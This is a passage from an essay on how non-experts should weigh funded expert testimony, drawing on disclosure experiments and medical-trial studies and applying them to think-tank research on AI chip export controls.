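If a novice has good evidence that one expert's interests have biased them, no such evidence about the other expert, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other expert more. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, which is harder for outsiders to detect. For example, researchers competing with other fields for money might habitually exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings.

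Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what happens when all the experts may have interests, or when nobody can tell which of them do. A senator hearing about AI chips from Nvidia, Anthropic and think tanks with donors on each side is in a similar position. The senator can't simply look for a disinterested expert, and may do better to look for points that experts concede against their own interests and facts on which opponents with separate data agree.

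Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. He argues that a novice who seems unable to judge an expert's answers can still use that record, because some expert claims become easy to check later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will know.

In 2025 most readers couldn't check CNAS's claim that AI chips were being smuggled on a large scale, but Jensen Huang's later admission to senators gave them much better grounds for accepting it. CNAS deserves some credit for being right about the smuggling, though it could still be wrong about the remedy.

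Levy doubts that such tests reliably give a novice a better justified opinion when experts disagree. This is a fair objection to using them to decide which expert is right. They are more useful for deciding how uncertain to remain. A novice who finds that both experts have a stake in the answer and neither has a track record has reason to remain very uncertain.

### Judging a claim by where it comes from

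A think tank might object that discounting research based on its funding commits the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of its origin. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who makes it.

The objection is right about arguments. If an analyst sets out premises that readers can check, and the conclusion follows from them, who pays the analyst doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Testimony is different because readers rely on the analyst's word. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the speaker until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions may still be true, but you no longer have a reason to believe them.

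Most security reports contain both arguments that readers can check and claims they have to take on trust. Readers can examine each step of Huang's argument that a ban on exports would push China to build better chips, but they mostly have to take his word for how much AI his Chinese competitors can already produce. His interest in the answer matters there, and a reader can discount that claim heavily and still find the argument persuasive.

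In practice, judging an argument also involves some reliance on testimony, because the analyst chooses which facts to include. Someone could make a sound case for chip limits from five true premises and leave out a fact that weakens it, and only a reader who knows the subject would notice. Other readers have to trust that nothing important is missing, so funding remains relevant even when every stated premise is true.

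### Looking for missing questions

An agenda effect doesn't justify discounting the answers. Suppose funding determines that an institute studies chip smuggling but doesn't affect what it finds. The funding then changes neither the probability that the institute reports widespread smuggling if it exists nor the probability that it does so if it doesn't exist, so the likelihood ratio stays at 3. A reader who discounts the report anyway loses good evidence about smuggling and learns nothing about the questions that went unfunded.

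Questions that no funder pays anyone to study need a different kind of correction. Suppose a team studying whether the limits make an attack on Taiwan more likely would report a danger 90% of the time if there were one, and 30% of the time if there weren't. If the team reports no danger, that result is 7 times as likely if there is no danger as if there is one (0.7 ÷ 0.1). If no funder pays for the study, there will be no report in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the lack of a report isn't evidence either way. An official who has read 20 careful reports on smuggling may still easily take it for reassurance.

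*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar point about AI regulation. Researchers don't choose problems at random, so officials who act only on existing evidence will neglect whatever is hard to measure, has never happened before or matters mainly to people outside the research community. The paper gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers disregarded safety warnings before the 1986 disaster partly because the shuttle had already launched successfully nine times.

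Casper and colleagues want regulation that makes AI companies produce more evidence, and they present calls to wait for evidence as a tactic that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used. They acknowledge that such calls can also be sincere. Their argument about neglected problems doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It applies to AI-risk philanthropy as much as to companies, because a donor interested in catastrophe may not fund research on ordinary failures of military software.

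To find missing questions, a reader can list what would have to be true for a policy to work, then check who has studied each item. For chip limits, the list might include how many chips get past the limits, how fast the rival can build its own and how its leaders would react. A reader can also look at cancelled and rejected projects. The Pentagon's cuts in 2025, for example, ended Nicholas Evans's study of how predictions about AI influence defence policy, leaving a gap that no list of publications would reveal.

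### Experiments on disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The hope is that people who know about an adviser's interest will discount the advice by the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported evidence that people don't do this, and that disclosure can make the advice itself worse.

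Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in full. He and his colleagues recruited 147 students to play a game with six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's written suggestion, and earned more the closer their estimate was to the true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this incentive to the estimator.

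| Average per jar | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosing the conflict of interest led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. The gap between the suggestion and the estimator's own estimate grew by only about $2.50, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. Estimators made larger errors with the disclosure than without it.

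Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discounting they expected from estimators, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both explanations.

The coin game was flawed because even advisers with no conflict tended to underestimate the jars, so an estimator who sensibly marked down an inflated suggestion might move away from the truth. Cain's follow-up used the sale prices of four houses, with 261 people and much better information. Suggestions averaged about $204,500 from advisers without a conflict, $236,137 from those with an undisclosed conflict, and $255,394 from those who had to write out a disclosure by hand. Estimators did discount significantly this time, which tended to make them more accurate, but the advice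 they were discounting was about $19,000 higher than when the conflict was undisclosed.

A warning can fail even when no adviser reacts to it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Students' answers moved strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. An alarming number in a think tank's summary may likewise still influence readers after they see the list of donors.

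Other researchers have found in experiments that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when advisers felt bound by a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), who discuss these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the designs made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew a narrow range for the true value, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying. In another, the system punished a bad adviser automatically once the listener asked for sanctions.

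Cain is defending his own results here, but the objection is strong. Analysts who overstate a military threat can nearly always say they believed it, and they may be telling the truth. For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

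Think tanks only partly resemble these games. Their analysts don't earn more when an official overestimates a rival's progress, so they have less reason to exaggerate. They also compete for readers, and a foolish forecast can embarrass them. But their questions have a wide range of plausible answers and feedback is slow, and Cain and his colleagues found disclosure least helpful under those conditions.

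### Whether people trust funded research less

Experiments with doctors have given mixed results. In a 2012 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, physicians had less confidence in drug trials funded by companies and the most confidence in those funded by the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, according to NEJM. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that physicians discounted even large, well-designed company trials. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding.

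Their concern is reasonable, but Cochrane has since found that the usual checks on methods don't explain why company trials report more favourable results. It is therefore defensible for a doctor to discount a well-designed company trial slightly, but a mistake to ignore its results altogether.

Later trials found little or no discounting. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that either disclosure had a large effect on French general practitioners' confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial among Dutch psychiatrists, the average credibility rating was 4.64 with a note about industry funding and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The psychiatrists rated unfavourable results more credible (5.10) than favourable ones (4.29), so they may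 have been sceptical of good news about drugs whoever funded the research.

Expert reviewers seem no better at using disclosures. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,500 real manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal. Reviewers said conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them, but seeing the disclosures had no effect on any of their quality ratings. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers lacked clear guidance on how to use the information. None of these experiments involved security research, where officials and journalists have even less guidance.

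### Disclosure, mixed funding and outside review

Disclosure is still worthwhile because it lets other people investigate. Without donor lists, nobody could compare reports by funder or notice that five institutes share a donor. The experiments give less reason to think that a disclosure in small print protects readers. A more useful disclosure would appear beside the main finding and cover who proposed the question, whether the funder saw a draft, and how many related studies the institute left unpublished. That number would help readers correct for the selective publication that Weatherall and colleagues simulated.

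Authors also don't always disclose their company ties. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't list such ties for five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't identify them.

Mixed funding can reduce the pressure from any one donor, but it does less than people might expect to make sources independent of one another. If five institutes are all funded by the same philanthropy, chipmaker and ministry, their errors may still be correlated, even though each has a variety of donors. Five institutes with one donor each, all different, could give an official more information, even though each would have a more obvious bias. They would also be less likely to water down their arguments to suit several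 donors, as one of the nuclear analysts complained of having to do. But each would be more vulnerable if its only donor stopped funding it.

Outside review can restore much of the evidential value that research loses because of its funding, if the reviewers are better at stopping false alarms than true ones. The institute with the worried donor, for example, would raise the alarm about 90% of serious threats and 60% of minor ones. If reviewers let through 95% of its true alarms and half of its false ones, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to about 2.9, almost as high as for an institute with no interest. If they share the institute's outlook and let through 95% of both, the ratio stays at 1.5, regardless of the number of reviewers.

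The choice of reviewers therefore matters more than their number. An institute funded by an AI-risk philanthropy would learn most from a reviewer who has other funders, doubts the threat, and can see the data as well as the draft. Given what the students did with suggested answers, that reviewer should also write down an estimate before reading the institute's. Such reviewers can be hard to find when the evidence is secret, because people cleared to see it often work for the government or used to, and may have learned the subject from the same colleagues as the authors.
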